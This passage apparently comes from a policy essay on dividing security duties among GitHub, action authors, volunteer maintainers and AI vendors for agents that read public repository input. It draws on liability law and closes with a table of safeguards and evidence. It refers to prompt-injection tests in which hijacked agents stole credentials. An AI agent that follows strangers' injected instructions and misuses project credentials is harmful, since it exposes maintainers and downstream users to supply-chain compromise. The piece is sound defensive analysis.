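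Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this kind of problem a "tragedy of common safety". It arises when either of two parties could prevent an accident but neither can tell which of them a court would hold liable. Suppose the precaution costs $60, the loss would be $100, and each party thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay for the loss. The precaution is worth taking, but each party would be spending $60 to avoid an expected liability of only $50, so neither takes it.

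They recommend rules of conduct enforced by fines that apply whether or not an accident happens, so that neither party can save money by waiting for the other to act. They acknowledge that their model assumes an ideal regulator, and that private interests may influence a real one. The EU's coming requirement for secure default settings is a rule of this kind, and GitHub can also enforce rules of conduct through its software.

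The problem should be easier to solve in repositories than in accidents, where the parties often have no time to communicate. Action authors can publish exactly which safeguards they supply and which they leave to maintainers. Dividing blame after an attack is less helpful. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a Colorado law that divides fault between AI developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. A similar law for agent workflows might be fair to victims, but maintainers couldn't use it to decide which precautions to take today.

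"Shared responsibility" is therefore useful only if it names one party for each safeguard and another to step in if the first does nothing.

### What volunteers take on when they enable an agent

Someone who publishes free code with a disclaimer has not promised to fix it. Users can inspect the code, pay someone else to maintain it or choose another library. On this view, a volunteer owes users honesty but no further work. That view is reasonable for most ordinary bugs.

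An agent that accepts public input creates a different kind of risk because it may let strangers use the project's credentials. If those credentials can lead to a release, the maintainer has exposed users to a danger that most of them will never notice. English and American law make a similar distinction. A passer-by generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who creates a danger must usually take reasonable care to prevent harm.

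*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* describes a related principle from the legal scholar Fletcher, who would impose strict liability on people who create far more risk for others than others create for them. The relationship between a library's maintainer and its users is one-sided in this way, because the users create almost no risk for the maintainer.

A maintainer who lets an agent read public input therefore takes on a new duty. *Governing AI Agents* quotes Ayres and Balkin's view that people should not owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. Few maintainers would give a publishing token to a human helper known to follow strangers' instructions.

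Strict liability would still be a bad rule for volunteers. Most could not pay a large claim, and the threat of one might discourage them from publishing free software. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa note that earlier research favoured regulation over liability when the people who cause harm can't pay for it.

A fair duty would be small enough for volunteers to meet in an evening. They should keep the caller check on unless the job has almost nothing worth stealing, and keep the agent away from anything a release job uses. If they receive a credible report, or no longer have time to read reports, they should switch the agent off. Nobody can fairly expect them to respond around the clock, investigate an attack like a security company, or compensate every user.

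This duty is reasonable mainly because the agent is optional. Some volunteers adopt one because they can't keep up with new issues, but they can switch it off and let the issues wait. Users would get slower answers, but they would notice the delay, and it would harm them less than a hidden risk to their computers.

Responsibility also depends on how much a volunteer could have known. A volunteer who carefully followed a vendor's instructions and copied its faulty example has taken reasonable care, so the vendor should be responsible for the flaw. That excuse no longer applies once the volunteer receives a private report explaining the problem. A company with paid staff should meet a higher standard from the beginning.

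### A duty for each safeguard

The table assigns each safeguard to the party that does best on the five tests. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from measurements across many projects or attacks, "moderate" if it comes from a few controlled tests or several documented cases, and "weak" if it rests on one incident or on argument alone.

| Safeguard | Best placed | Fallback | Strength of the evidence |
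|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a caller check that is on by default | Action author | GitHub, through rules on who can start workflows | Strong that built-in checks protect more projects than maintainers' own; moderate for the default itself |
| Decide whether the public may start the agent, and limit its credentials and tools | Maintainer | Action author, by refusing the most dangerous combinations | Moderate: restricting tools stopped all four thefts in the GitInject tests |
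| Keep the checkout token off the disk | GitHub, as author of the checkout action | Maintainer | Moderate: this stopped three of the four thefts and no useful task failed |
| Load instruction files only from the trusted branch | Action author | Maintainer | Moderate that hostile files are dangerous; weak for this remedy, which GitInject didn't test |
| Keep the model key out of reach of the agent's tools | Action author | Maintainer, with a separate key and a spending limit | Moderate: several researchers have demonstrated leaks |
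| Keep low-trust jobs from writing to a release job's cache | GitHub | Maintainer, by building releases without a cache | Weak: one incident, partly reconstructed |
| Check the agent's answer before a script uses it | Maintainer | Action author, with restricted answer formats | Strong that the gap is common; weak on how well the checks work in practice |
| Train the model to resist injected instructions | Model developer | Action author and maintainer, by limiting what a hijacked agent can do | Strong that resistance varies between models and that none of the 13 tested was immune |
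| Warn users about a flaw in an action | Action author | GitHub, by notifying projects that use the action | Moderate: in several cases, users depended on the researcher's article |
| Act on a report about a project's workflow | Maintainer | A foundation or dependent company, with the maintainer's agreement | Moderate that reports go unanswered; weak for the fallback |
| Wait before installing new releases | Dependent company | Package registry, by holding suspicious releases | Weak: an inference from the Cline release |
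| Pay for security reviews of volunteer projects | Dependent companies, through a foundation | GitHub and the AI vendors | Weak: argument alone |
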